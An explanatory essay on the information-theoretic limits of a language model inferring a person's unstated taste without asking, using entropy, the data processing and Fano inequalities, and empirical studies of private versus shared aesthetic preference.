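# How much of a person's unstated preferences a language model can recover without asking: the information-theoretic limits

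## What does it mean for a preference to be missing from a model's prior?

People's requests to a language model usually leave out most of what they would care about in the result. Suppose someone writes, "Design my living room. It is four metres by five, the window faces north, and I can spend 3,000 euros." The request gives the size, the light and the budget, but leaves open the colour of the walls, whether the sofa faces the window or the television, how warm the lamps are, how much sits on the shelves, whether the chairs match, and several dozen other things. Two people who would dislike each other's ideal room could send this same request, and nothing in it would show which of them had sent it.

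Taste here means the pattern of one person's preferences over the options in some domain, such as living rooms. In everyday use, the word also covers shared standards of quality. Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its Opus 4.7 model as more "tasteful", which a spokesperson explained as producing outputs closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great work. A model can learn that standard from text because practitioners write about it, but one person's wish for bare walls and a lot of cushions isn't part of the standard.

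A model furnishing the room can learn from its training corpus how tastes are distributed in the population, including how many people like pale walls, which rugs go with which sofas, and what people in dark flats complain about. It can also use the context, which is the information it receives about this particular person, such as the prompt, a profile or past messages. For example, someone who mentions a toddler and two cats probably does not want a white linen sofa. The model lacks everything else about the person's taste until they supply it. Elicitation means getting it from them, by asking or by showing them options to judge.

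*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) writes the ideal output as f(E, I), where E is the explicit information in a request and I is the implicit information. The model can compute only f(E), or f(E, Î), where Î is its guess at I. This definition of I covers both domain conventions and a user's fine-grained requirements. Conventions, such as the need for a sofa to fit through the door, appear throughout the training corpus, but a particular person's dislike of overhead lighting usually doesn't, so only that dislike is missing from the model's prior.

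*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests models on gaps of this sort. In one case, a simulated user asks for restaurants in Mumbai without mentioning that they avoid spicy food. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, uncovered this with its third question, which was about dietary restrictions. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, needed five questions, including some about regional dishes and festivals. A model can learn from its corpus that dietary restrictions are worth asking about, but not how this user will answer.

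### Counting what is missing

Tsaknakis and colleagues compare the task to the game Twenty Questions. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities on average, so twenty answers can single out one object among 2²⁰, a little over a million. A bit is the information in one such answer when yes and no are equally likely. The unit comes from the founding paper of information theory, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which measured information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities and credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey. Shannon's theory ignores what a message means and requires only that it be "one selected from a set of possible messages", a description that also fits a person's taste.

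Suppose there are eight living-room styles and a person is equally likely to prefer any of them. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining options, so three answers are enough to identify the preferred style. The uncertainty is therefore log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Real tastes cluster, and entropy extends the count to uneven cases. It is the average uncertainty about an unknown quantity, in bits; for a taste T,

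H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the probability of each possible taste. Say half of all people favour one style, a quarter another, an eighth a third and a sixteenth a fourth, while the last four styles share the remaining sixteenth equally. The entropy is then exactly 2 bits. A model with these shares from its corpus starts one bit better off than a program that has only the list of styles, and it does so before the user has typed a word. The shares are its prior: the probabilities it assigns to a person's possible tastes before that person has told it anything.

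Context comes next. Conditional entropy, H(T | C), is the average uncertainty about taste that remains after one learns the context C. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, so here it is the drop:

I(T; C) = H(T) − H(T | C).

If a user is equally likely to prefer any of eight styles, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about their preference. A clue that rules out half the styles leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between the clue and the preference is 1 bit. If only half of all users give such a clue, and the absence of a clue is uninformative, the average remaining uncertainty is 2.5 bits and the mutual information falls to half a bit.

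These are averages, so they can overstate how much a question reveals about unusual people. Suppose that, with the uneven shares from earlier, someone is asked whether they favour the most popular style. A yes leaves 0 bits of uncertainty, while a no leaves seven styles whose rescaled probabilities again give 2 bits. The question is worth 1 bit on average, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about a person with a less common taste.

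The missing information about a person's taste can now be written as

H(T | D, C),

with D for the corpus and C for the context. It is the average uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of both. For a prolific blogger whose name appears in the prompt and whose posts about furniture are in the corpus, it may be small. For most people D contains the population and hardly anything about them. An actual model may also have the wrong probabilities, and then its predictions carry a penalty on top of the entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they agree); more computation can shrink the penalty but not the entropy underneath.

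A whole room involves many choices, and their bits add up only if the choices are unrelated. Two unrelated yes-or-no choices that each split the population evenly carry 2 bits. If the choices are pale or dark walls and a pale or dark floor, and nine in ten people want the two to match, the pair carries only about 1.47 bits, because the wall color mostly determines the floor color. Thirty unrelated choices among four equally likely options would carry 60 bits, but only 3 if they all followed from one of eight equally likely styles.

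Tastes that vary continuously, such as how light the walls should be, pose a further difficulty, because no finite number of bits specifies a point on a continuous scale exactly. Shannon made continuous sources discrete by quantising them (rounding to a chosen set of levels), and tastes need the same treatment. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, with people spread evenly along it, a preference takes about 3.3 bits to the nearest ten, 6.6 bits to the nearest one and 10 bits to the nearest tenth. Each halving of the rounding interval adds one bit. Any statement of how many bits someone's taste in wall colour contains must therefore include a precision, and a sensible choice is the smallest difference that the person would notice or mind. The amount by which a clue reduces uncertainty need not depend on the precision. For example, a clue that confines the preference to the darker half of the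 scale removes 1 bit at any of these precisions.

Bits also don't measure how much a preference matters. A bit that distinguishes cream from ivory counts the same as one that distinguishes carpet from bare concrete, although the person may care a great deal about one distinction and not at all about the other.

### Unstated, unrecognised and unformed preferences

These calculations assume that the person's preference is definite and that the model lacks it. They don't establish whether the person can readily call it to mind.

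People often know the preferences they leave unstated and could state them at once. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader who writes that they like articles on science and dislike finance. When asked about hobbies, the reader says that they play tennis and read a lot about it, which simply hadn't come to mind earlier. To write out their preferences in full, people have to work out which features matter, weigh them against each other and foresee odd cases, so even those who try hard are likely to leave things out.

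People can recognise other preferences but not state them in advance. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training models to help people find out what they want, describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, so the user asks for "maybe a unique tone?". The model asks what kind of unique tone, and the user has no idea. The user then finds an emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant. Only after several more turns does the user realise they want an essay that reveals a good deal but keeps its emotions in check. The emotional and cooler drafts helped the user work this out, but the direct question did not.

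Kim and colleagues model a user as having a set of intents they can already articulate and a surrounding set of refinements they would adopt if a response surfaced them. For example, someone who wants a poem with "an animal" in it sees a draft about a dog and realises that they want a pet. The researchers instructed two off-the-shelf models to support this kind of discovery. Qwen3-8B tended to offer concrete options, and its discovery score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mainly asked clarifying questions, and its score in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The users in these trials were simulations that could not articulate an intent before discovering it, so the contrast partly reflects the experimental setup.

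A person may also not have formed a preference at all. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their framework excludes such cases. It assumes that users are already disposed towards what they discover, while real users may start with no direction and construct one during the conversation. H(T | D, C) then has no settled meaning, because T does not yet have a value. One can still ask what the person would come to want after seeing particular options in a particular order, but that is a different quantity, and questioning the person may change it.

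### Where the prior comes from, and why the default is common taste

A language model's prior over preferences is a by-product of learning to predict text. Shannon showed the principle on a small scale by generating imitation English from statistics alone. Letters drawn at their usual frequencies produced gibberish, letter pairs and triples produced something closer to English, and word pairs produced stretches such as "attack on an English writer". Language models apply the same principle with far longer contexts. To predict how a sentence beginning "we finally painted the living room" continues, a model needs some estimate of how often people write about choosing white, sage green or terracotta. This can differ from how often people choose each colour, because people who write about interiors are not a random sample of the people who live in them. Even a model that fits its corpus perfectly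 can therefore misestimate the population's preferences.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, prompted Claude 4 Sonnet for the names of US states together with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, its probabilities closely matched the states' frequencies in RedPajama, an open training corpus, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12. When the prompt simply asked for a state, the model repeatedly answered California and Texas. States are not tastes, but the same gap between the distribution a model can report and its default answer appears with living rooms.

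Part of the explanation is post-training, in which developers adjust a model using people's judgements of its answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that these judges have a typicality bias, meaning they favour familiar text. They model an answer's score as its true usefulness plus α times the log-probability that the model gave it before post-training. To test for the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and found a positive α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. Post-training rewards high scores and penalises moving away from the original model, with weight β. The optimum raises each original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β and then adjusts for true usefulness. Among equally useful answers, only the power changes their relative probabilities. On the eight uneven styles, γ = 2 would raise the most popular from 50% of answers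 to 75%, and γ = 3 would raise it to about 88%.

We should expect such ties in matters of taste. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people judged each pair of answers to open-ended requests, and they often disagreed about which was better. Two designs can tie on average because nobody minds which they get, or because half the judges love one and half love the other. Averaging the judges' scores hides this difference, and the typicality bias breaks the tie in both cases.

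Researchers dispute how narrow model defaults are in practice. Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time and reported two clusters, one around time as a river and one around time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found the river in 80.5% of 750 responses, with a long tail of rarer comparisons and no second cluster. Among responses that used a single metaphor, the variety was equivalent to 1.86 equally common metaphors, or about 0.9 bits (log base 2 of 1.86, a conversion not in the paper). Nobody has measured whether people would show more variety. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so its dominance could reflect a collapse in variety or a prior that matches human usage. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot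 with crowd workers but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the values people prefer in responses with the values models express. In the study, 15,000 people in five countries chose among responses to everyday requests, written to differ in the values behind them, and 21 models answered the same requests freely. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that held only 41% of the people's scores. Four independent samples from a model included a response with traditional values in 15% of cases on average, but a single prompt asking for four responses with diverse values raised that to 60%.

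This kind of variety does not by itself identify what one person wants. With the uneven shares above, a model that always proposes the most popular style suits half of all users. A model that proposes styles in proportion to their popularity suits only a third, because it matches each person only as often as it proposes their style. With no context and only one answer to give, the most popular style is the better guess. Variety becomes useful when the model shows several designs together and the person picks one, because the pick adds information that was in neither the corpus nor the context.

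## Can computation supply information about a person that the data lack?

When two people with opposite tastes send a model the same living-room request, it gives them the same answer or draws their answers from the same distribution. A more capable model couldn't tell them apart either, because it would receive the same input from both.

The general version of this argument rests on three assumptions about a person with taste T, a corpus D and a context C:

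- The corpus holds no record of this person's taste.
- Someone who already knew the population distribution and the context would learn nothing more about T from the corpus.
- The model computes its answer, A, from the corpus and the context alone, apart from random numbers that have nothing to do with the person.

The population distribution here includes both average tastes and how tastes vary with age, city, income and anything else a context might reveal. The argument therefore already accounts for every inference the model could make of the form "people who write like this tend to like that".

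If the assumptions hold, the answer carries no more information about the person's taste than the context does. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, by which no processing of data can increase the information they carry about something else. The proof, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019) include in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, is short:

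I(T; A) = H(T) − H(T | A) ≤ H(T) − H(T | A, D, C) = H(T) − H(T | D, C) = I(T; D, C).

The inequality holds because extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average. The next step drops A because the model computed it from D and C, so A adds no information about the person for anyone who already has both. Once the population distribution is known, D adds no information about the person beyond what C provides, and the result becomes I(T; A) ≤ I(T; C).

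The proof doesn't depend on the model's size, architecture or running time. Written reasoning before the answer doesn't change the result either, since the model computes each step from D, C and the earlier steps. If a request leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the client's taste, those 2 bits remain however long the model reasons.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the same inequality to language models and expresses the limit as a fraction. The "reliability ceiling" of a task is I(X; Y)/H(Y), where X is the prompt and Y is the target output. With eight equally likely styles and a clue that gives 1 bit, the ceiling is one third, which is the share of the information about the style that the clue supplies. A model at the ceiling still has four styles to choose from, so its success rate is a quarter, not a third.

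### What a more capable model improves

A more capable model can still predict people better than a weaker one. Log loss, a standard score for probabilistic predictions, separates the part that it can improve from the part that it can't. If a model gave probability q(t) to the taste that a person turns out to have, its loss is −log₂ q(t) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 6 bits for a probability of 1/64. Averaged over people whose tastes follow the true distribution p, the loss is

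Σ p(t) log₂ [1/q(t)] = Σ p(t) log₂ [1/p(t)] + Σ p(t) log₂ [p(t)/q(t)].

The first sum on the right is the entropy H(T), and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is never negative. The same split holds within each context, so the average loss of a model that uses context is H(T | C) plus the average divergence.

The eight uneven living-room styles, whose shares run from a half down to 1/64, show how this works for four possible priors.

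| The model's prior | Probability of the most popular style | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true shares | 50% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal probabilities | 12.5% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| True shares squared and rescaled | 75% | 2 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| True shares cubed and rescaled | 88% | 2 | 1.19 | 3.19 |

No prior gets below 2 bits, and a narrower prior can be worse. The squared and cubed shares correspond to γ = 2 and γ = 3 in the account of typicality bias by Zhang, Yu and colleagues. The cubed shares give the popular style so much weight that the model does worse than one that treats all eight styles alike. Sharpening a prior, in the sense that lowers the loss, means bringing it closer to the true distribution, which sometimes requires spreading it out.

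Researchers who study how models improve with scale use the same split. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets the measured loss as the entropy of the data plus the divergence between the data and the model. It treats the divergence as the part that unlimited data, model size and computing power would remove. Majumdar derives a scaling law of this form, in which the number of parameters and the amount of training data affect only the reducible part of the loss, not the conditional entropy of the output given the input.

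Even the divergence may not fall to zero if the training and test data differ. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* also considers models trained on one collection of images, YFCC100M, and tested on another, ImageNet. A perfect model of YFCC100M would still have a loss on ImageNet equal to ImageNet's entropy plus the divergence between the two collections. A similar mismatch arises when a model learns about interiors from people who write about them and then serves people who don't. The model can correct for some of this if the corpus also contains surveys or sales figures, but more computation can't supply statistics that nobody collected.

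### Limits on the error rate and on the message

Fano's inequality converts the remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. Suppose a model has guessed a person's taste and someone wants to remove whatever uncertainty is left. They can ask whether the guess was right, which settles at most 1 bit. If it was wrong, they still have to find out which of the other M − 1 tastes the person has, and that takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The remaining uncertainty therefore can't exceed 1 bit plus the error rate times log₂(M − 1). For M equally likely tastes, this gives

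P(error) ≥ 1 − [I(T; C) + 1] / log₂ M.

If a person is equally likely to have any of 1,024 tastes, identifying theirs takes 10 bits of information. A context that supplies 3 of those bits leaves 7 unknown, so by Fano's inequality any model must be wrong about at least (10 − 3 − 1)/10 = 60% of people.

How much worse the model does depends on how the 3 bits are distributed. If the context contains a tip that names the right taste about 40% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, the tip provides 3 bits, and a model that follows it errs about 60% of the time. If instead 30% of users state their taste in full and the rest reveal nothing about theirs, the context still provides 3 bits on average, but the error rate is 70%. If every request narrows the possibilities to 128 tastes, the context again provides 3 bits, but the model is wrong more than 99% of the time.

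These figures count every miss as an error, although people are often happy with something close to their favourite. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for such cases that replaces M with M/N, where N is the largest number of tastes that one answer can satisfy. If each room would please people with any of 16 neighbouring tastes, the minimum error rate in the example falls from 60% to 33%. If it would please people with any of 64, the inequality no longer guarantees any errors. The inequality is also weaker when some tastes are more common than others. With the eight uneven styles, a model with no context is right for about half of the population.

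The limit also covers instructions that people write on purpose. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a designer whose preferences over outcomes form a reward function, r\*, which assigns a score to each outcome. The designer puts information about r\* into a message of k bits, and an AI system builds its own version, r̂, from the message. They prove that

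I(r\*; r̂) ≤ k,

so a k-bit message can't convey more than k bits about what the designer wants. There are only 2ᵏ possible messages, so the message has an entropy of at most k bits, and r̂ can't share more information with the message than the message contains. The data processing inequality then covers the whole path from r\* through the message to r̂. If designers can vary the length of the message, the length itself becomes a signal and the average can be a little shorter. By the formula that Marklund and colleagues give for this case, conveying 100 bits takes at least 92 bits on average.

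The length of an ordinary prompt is a very loose upper limit on how much information it contains about the person's taste. The living-room request has about 100 characters, or 800 bits at eight bits per character, but nearly all of it concerns the size of the room, the light and the budget. The mutual information between the message and the person's taste may be close to zero.

Marklund and colleagues also argue that specifying a safe objective for an extremely capable system would take a prohibitive number of bits. Their theorem assumes that one outcome's score gives no information about another's or, in an extended version, that groups of outcomes are independent in this way. Tastes cluster, so the enormous numbers from that theorem don't apply to preferences about living rooms. The message bound does apply, since it needs no such assumption, but it covers only a single message sent in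 advance. One remedy they suggest is to let the system ask the designer questions as it works, in which case each reply is a further message with its own bits.

### Where the assumptions fail

People who have published a great deal about themselves, such as a prolific furniture blogger, are the clearest exceptions. The model can use their posts only if the context indicates who is asking. A name alone may carry no information about wall colours, and the corpus alone doesn't show whose room this is, but together they can determine the answer. The ceiling for such a person is therefore I(T; D, C), which can be large even when I(T; D) and I(T; C) are both zero. Adding one word to the prompt, such as a name, can raise the ceiling by many bits.

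A corpus can also contain traces of a person who never wrote about their own tastes, such as an estate agent's photographs of the person's flat or a sister's description of a lamp the person sent back. These traces add information about the person beyond the population distribution. How much information they add in practice is an empirical question.

Besides the corpus and the prompt, many models draw on web searches, files and notes on earlier conversations. Majumdar treats these as additions to the context and proves that an addition C̃ raises the ceiling by I(C̃; Y | X)/H(Y), the share of the output's uncertainty that C̃ removes beyond what the prompt already removed. The data processing inequality then applies to the enlarged context. A model with access to someone's photo library may have far more information about them than one without it, but the extra information comes from the photographs.

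Majumdar also divides the gap below a perfect score into two parts. The resolvable part comes from missing information that someone could in principle supply, and Majumdar's examples include a user's style preferences. The subjective part has no fixed value, because the right output depends on the reader or the cultural moment, and no added context can close it. Majumdar puts creative writing in this category, but the boundary shifts when the model writes for one particular person. Whether that person likes a poem usually has a definite answer, which they can report, even though whether the poem is good may not.

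The inequality also assumes, less obviously, that the client's taste was settled before the model answered. The essayist rfarell (2025) observes in *The Structure of Opacity* that a public prediction about a person can alter that person's incentives and self-conception. Similarly, a client might grow to love the sofa that the model proposed, and their taste would then match the answer better than the context could explain. The inequality doesn't cover this case because the taste T now depends on the answer A, but the model still hasn't inferred anything about the client that was true beforehand.

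### Clues that only a stronger model can read

Mutual information measures what a reasoner with unlimited computing power could extract. Actual models have less, so a context can contain a clue that is of no use to them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that allows for this. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a system is able to use. H_V(T | C) is the lowest average log loss that any rule in V can reach with the context, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without it. The usable information is the difference:

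I_V(C → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | C).

Encrypted text shows how far usable information can differ from Shannon information. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computation can recover the plain text from an encrypted message, so both versions carry the same Shannon information about, say, an opponent's plans. But a program that can process language and can't break the code gets almost no usable information from the encrypted version and plenty from the plain text. Decryption therefore creates usable information for that program, although under the data processing inequality no processing can increase Shannon information.

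Milder versions of this should be common with tastes. Suppose a user attaches a list of forty favourite films to the living-room request. A weak model may identify little beyond the genres, while a stronger one may detect that most of the films share a sparse, dim style of interior. Since both models have the same list, the stronger model's advantage appears in the log-loss split as a smaller divergence. The divergence therefore measures both a mistaken idea of the population and an inability to interpret the clues the person has given.

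Xu and colleagues also prove that enlarging V can only lower H_V(T | C), which equals the Shannon value H(T | C) when V contains every possible rule. A stronger model can approach that limit but can't go below it. If the context is independent of the taste, the usable information is zero for every V. For example, no model could learn anything about a user's taste from forty films picked by a random number generator.

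This makes the floor hard to locate from models' performance. If the best available model has a loss of 5 bits, then H(T | C) is at most 5 bits, but a later model may find clues that the current one misses. A plateau in performance is therefore only weak evidence that no clues remain. There is stronger evidence when many people provide the same context but turn out to have different tastes, because no model can tell them apart from that context.

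In a blog post, Nottingham disputes that computation creates information even in this restricted sense, arguing that the information enters through the choice of processing function. Someone who tries every possible key has to know the target language to recognise the plain text, and a neural network's ability to extract useful features comes from a great deal of training data. The objection doesn't quite fit the example of Xu and colleagues, in which the public key determines the decryption and nobody has to recognise the right output. But it fits tastes well, because a model can extract hints about a person's taste in lamps from a list of films only if its training corpus contains many people who wrote about both. Computation combines the connection learned from the corpus with the films listed in the context.

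Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss a harder case in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength from the rules and a simple learning algorithm, without any human games. It gained little or no information by Shannon's measure, but Finzi and colleagues reasonably argue that this measure leaves out what AlphaZero learned. They propose measuring epiplexity, the structure in data that an observer with limited computing power can learn, separately from the content that such an observer can't predict. Computation can increase the amount of structure available to learn.

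The rules of chess, however, determine which moves are best. In the terms used above, the conditional entropy of the best move given the rules is zero, so all of AlphaZero's difficulty lay in the divergence. Finzi and colleagues' examples of unpredictable content include files of randomly generated API keys, the codes that identify programs to online services. For the model, the part of a person's taste that can't be predicted from the population or the context is more like such a key than like a chess move. Taste presumably has causes, but even a model that exactly captured how upbringing shapes taste would need information about this person's upbringing. Training on millions of simulated clients might improve the model's inferences from clues without providing any information about the client who has just written.

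### Great intelligence and little data

A well-known opposing intuition is that a great enough intelligence needs hardly any data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, illustrated it in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second, and a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 tries to decode it. About four million bits arrive in six weeks, and further batches follow every ten years. From the first few batches, people work out most of the physics of the universe that sent them. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of video of a falling apple.

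His reason is that "the physics of our universe is not that complicated in an absolute sense". One uncompressed 640 by 480 webcam frame contains about 7 million bits, and the laws that govern everything in it fit in a few short equations. Human physicists needed far more data than that to find those laws, so he concludes that they used it very inefficiently.

The story doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, and Yudkowsky says so. He accepts that each new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit with no correlation to a quantity conveys nothing about it. He claims that humans are very far from the limit. For physics, that would mean a small conditional entropy and a huge divergence, which is when more intelligence helps most.

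A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the webcam example fails even for physics. Under Newton's law, two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but the force is around ten billion times weaker than that of a gentle breeze, and no webcam could detect it. An apple's fall would also look the same to a camera on an accelerating spaceship. Later frames mostly repeat earlier ones, so the two-thousandth adds almost nothing. A high pixel count doesn't guarantee much information either, since a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains very little.

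In the reply, titotal interprets Yudkowsky as saying that the frames would make these theories probable. Yudkowsky wrote only that relativity would be under consideration, so the two are partly arguing about different claims. But titotal has the stronger argument about evidence. The post opens with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass and invites readers to deduce relativity from them. Both are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that confidently inferred either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

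The intuition still holds when a short rule links the observations to the unknown. A capable mind can then infer a lot from little data, provided that the observations are precise enough to reveal the rule. Physics often meets this condition because the same law governs every falling object, so observing any one of them provides evidence about the law. rfarell similarly describes intelligence as the ability to exploit structure. The essay distinguishes questions that a better idea could answer from questions for which the relevant data are missing, and adds that a superintelligence "cannot recover bits the world no longer contains". A living person, however, still has the missing bits about their own taste and can usually be asked for them.

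Other people's rooms are weaker evidence about one person's taste than other falling objects are about gravity, because tastes differ between people. Observations of a million households give a very precise estimate of the population distribution. Another million add almost nothing about the person who is asking, because the remaining uncertainty is about where that person falls within the distribution.

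The intuition fits tastes to the extent that one preference predicts another. In the earlier example of a room with thirty choices among four options each, if all the choices follow from a single style, a photograph of one corner might reveal all of them, and a stronger model would be better at recognising the style. If the choices are unrelated and the four options are equally likely, a photograph that reveals ten choices leaves 40 of the original 60 bits unknown, and a superintelligence could do no better than random guessing on the other twenty. Real tastes lie somewhere between these extremes, and only observations of people can show where.

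## How much of a person's taste is their own, and how much is shared or random?

Ratings of the same objects by many people show how far tastes differ, provided that each person rates every object at least twice. Suppose three people rate photographs of three living rooms from 1 to 7, and then do so again a week later. With invented ratings, the result might look like this:

| | Bare room | Panelled room | Cluttered room | Person's average |
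|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6, 6 | 3, 5 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 5, 7 | 5 |
| Cleo | 5, 5 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| Item mean | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom row gives the item means, the average rating of each room. Differences between them reflect shared taste, and on the whole these people prefer the bare room. Ben's ratings average one point above the overall mean of 4. The cluttered room's mean is 3, so from these two facts alone we would expect him to rate it 3 + 1 = 4. He gives it 5 and then 7, which averages 6, so he likes it 2 points more than expected. This is private taste, the part of a person's departure from the item mean that recurs when they rate the object again. The difference between his 5 and his 7 is noise, the part that changes between occasions.

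A single round of ratings can't separate private taste from noise. In the first week Ana gives the panelled room 3, one point below its mean, which looks like a mild dislike. A week later she gives it 5, which brings her average rating up to the room's mean.

Researchers compare the parts by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the variances of unrelated parts add up to the total variance. In the table, the squared distances of the 18 ratings from the overall average sum to 54. Differences between the rooms' average ratings account for 12, differences between people's averages for 12, recurring reactions of particular people to particular rooms for 24, and noise for 6. The rooms' average ratings, which a model might learn from its corpus, therefore account for only 22% of the variance. Analyses of real data also correct for the noise that remains in an average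 of two ratings.

Ben's extra point may mean that he likes all these rooms more than Ana and Cleo do, or just that he uses higher numbers. Either way, it doesn't affect which room he would choose.

Hönekopp proposed the beholder index in *Once More* (2006). It divides private taste by the sum of private and shared taste, leaving out noise. One version, bi₁, ignores differences between the average ratings people give, and equals 24/(24 + 12) = 0.67 for the invented table. The other, bi₂, counts those differences as private taste and equals 36/48 = 0.75.

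Hönekopp devised the index because he thought psychologists were wrong to conclude that people agree about who is attractive just because average ratings of faces were highly reliable. Averages over many people can be reliable even when individuals barely agree. If individuals' ratings correlate with one another at only 0.10, the average ratings from one group of 80 people will still correlate at about 0.90 with those from another group of 80. Similarly, a model could predict the average rating of a sofa almost perfectly but still predict poorly what one customer likes.

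In his three experiments, groups of 31, 31 and 100 people in Germany rated between 54 and 77 photographs of faces twice, a week apart. The values of bi₁ were 0.49, 0.56 and 0.44, so private and shared taste were about equally strong. The second value came from an experiment with Asian, Black and white faces and raters, which Hönekopp had expected to bring out more private taste. In the third experiment, people who gave higher ratings on average also tended to look at the faces for longer. Their higher ratings therefore seem to partly reflect real liking, which favours bi₂. The values of bi₂ were 0.57, 0.65 and 0.57.

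The index depends on which objects people rate. When Hönekopp reanalysed only the faces with middling average ratings, bi₁ rose to 0.84. With only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 0.35. The variance due to private taste was similar in the two sets (0.64 and 0.68), but the variance between faces rose from 0.13 to 1.26. Similarly, once a model proposing living rooms has used its prior to discard the designs that almost nobody likes, the remaining ones should differ little in average appeal, and the choice among them should depend mostly on private taste.

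### Faces, paintings and buildings

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied Hönekopp's method to 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces. Ninety-five heterosexual women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, rated both sets on a seven-point scale and returned a week later to rate them again. The researchers had chosen pictures that varied widely in appeal, since a uniform set would have inflated the index. They asked about half of the women to follow their own taste and the rest to judge what other people would like. In the own-taste group, the variance divided as follows:

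| Source of variance | Abstract paintings | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Person by picture (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| People's averages | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Differences between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| **Beholder index, bi₁** | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| **Beholder index, bi₂** | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Leder and colleagues say private taste explains around 75% of the total variance for paintings, but that figure comes from the index, which excludes noise. Private taste accounts for 46.5% of all the variance, or about 60% with people's average ratings included. They had no suitable way to test whether the indices for paintings and faces differed significantly, but the gap is wide, and the women also agreed less about the paintings. Two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2 for paintings, against about 0.5 for faces. Each woman's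 own ratings a week apart correlated at 0.71 for paintings and 0.80 for faces, so carelessness doesn't explain why the women disagreed about the paintings.

The other half of the women had a good idea of which faces people find attractive. Their average ratings correlated with those of the own-taste group at 0.98 for faces, but only 0.64 for paintings. People seem to have a weaker sense of what others like in abstract art, which may also make the average taste harder to learn from what they write.

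Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared five kinds of image, including interior architecture, which is closer to living rooms than faces or abstract paintings are. People largely agreed about faces and landscapes but differed strongly over interiors, building exteriors and artworks. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, reports the agreement as 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. These percentages come from correlations between people, so they rank the domains by agreement but can't be compared directly with the variance shares above.

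In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and the outsides of buildings, and again agreed more about landscapes. Each person's own judgments were about equally consistent in every domain, as Vessel and colleagues also found, so noise doesn't explain the difference. The order doesn't depend on rating scales either. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people also agreed most about faces, then landscapes, when they had to press keys rapidly to keep their favourite images on the screen.

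The researchers suggest that people value similar features in faces and landscapes because judging them has consequences in daily life. Art and architecture don't have this shared relevance for most people, who therefore rely on their own varied experience. The institute acknowledges that the cause remains unclear. The explanation fits interiors less well than paintings, since a person's living room affects them every day, although a photograph of somebody else's doesn't. Shared associations are another possible explanation. Vessel and Rubin (2010), in *Beauty and the beholder*, found high agreement about real-world scenes and much less about newly invented abstract images, which have no familiar meaning. But people also disagree about buildings, which are familiar, so recognisable content isn't enough to produce agreement.

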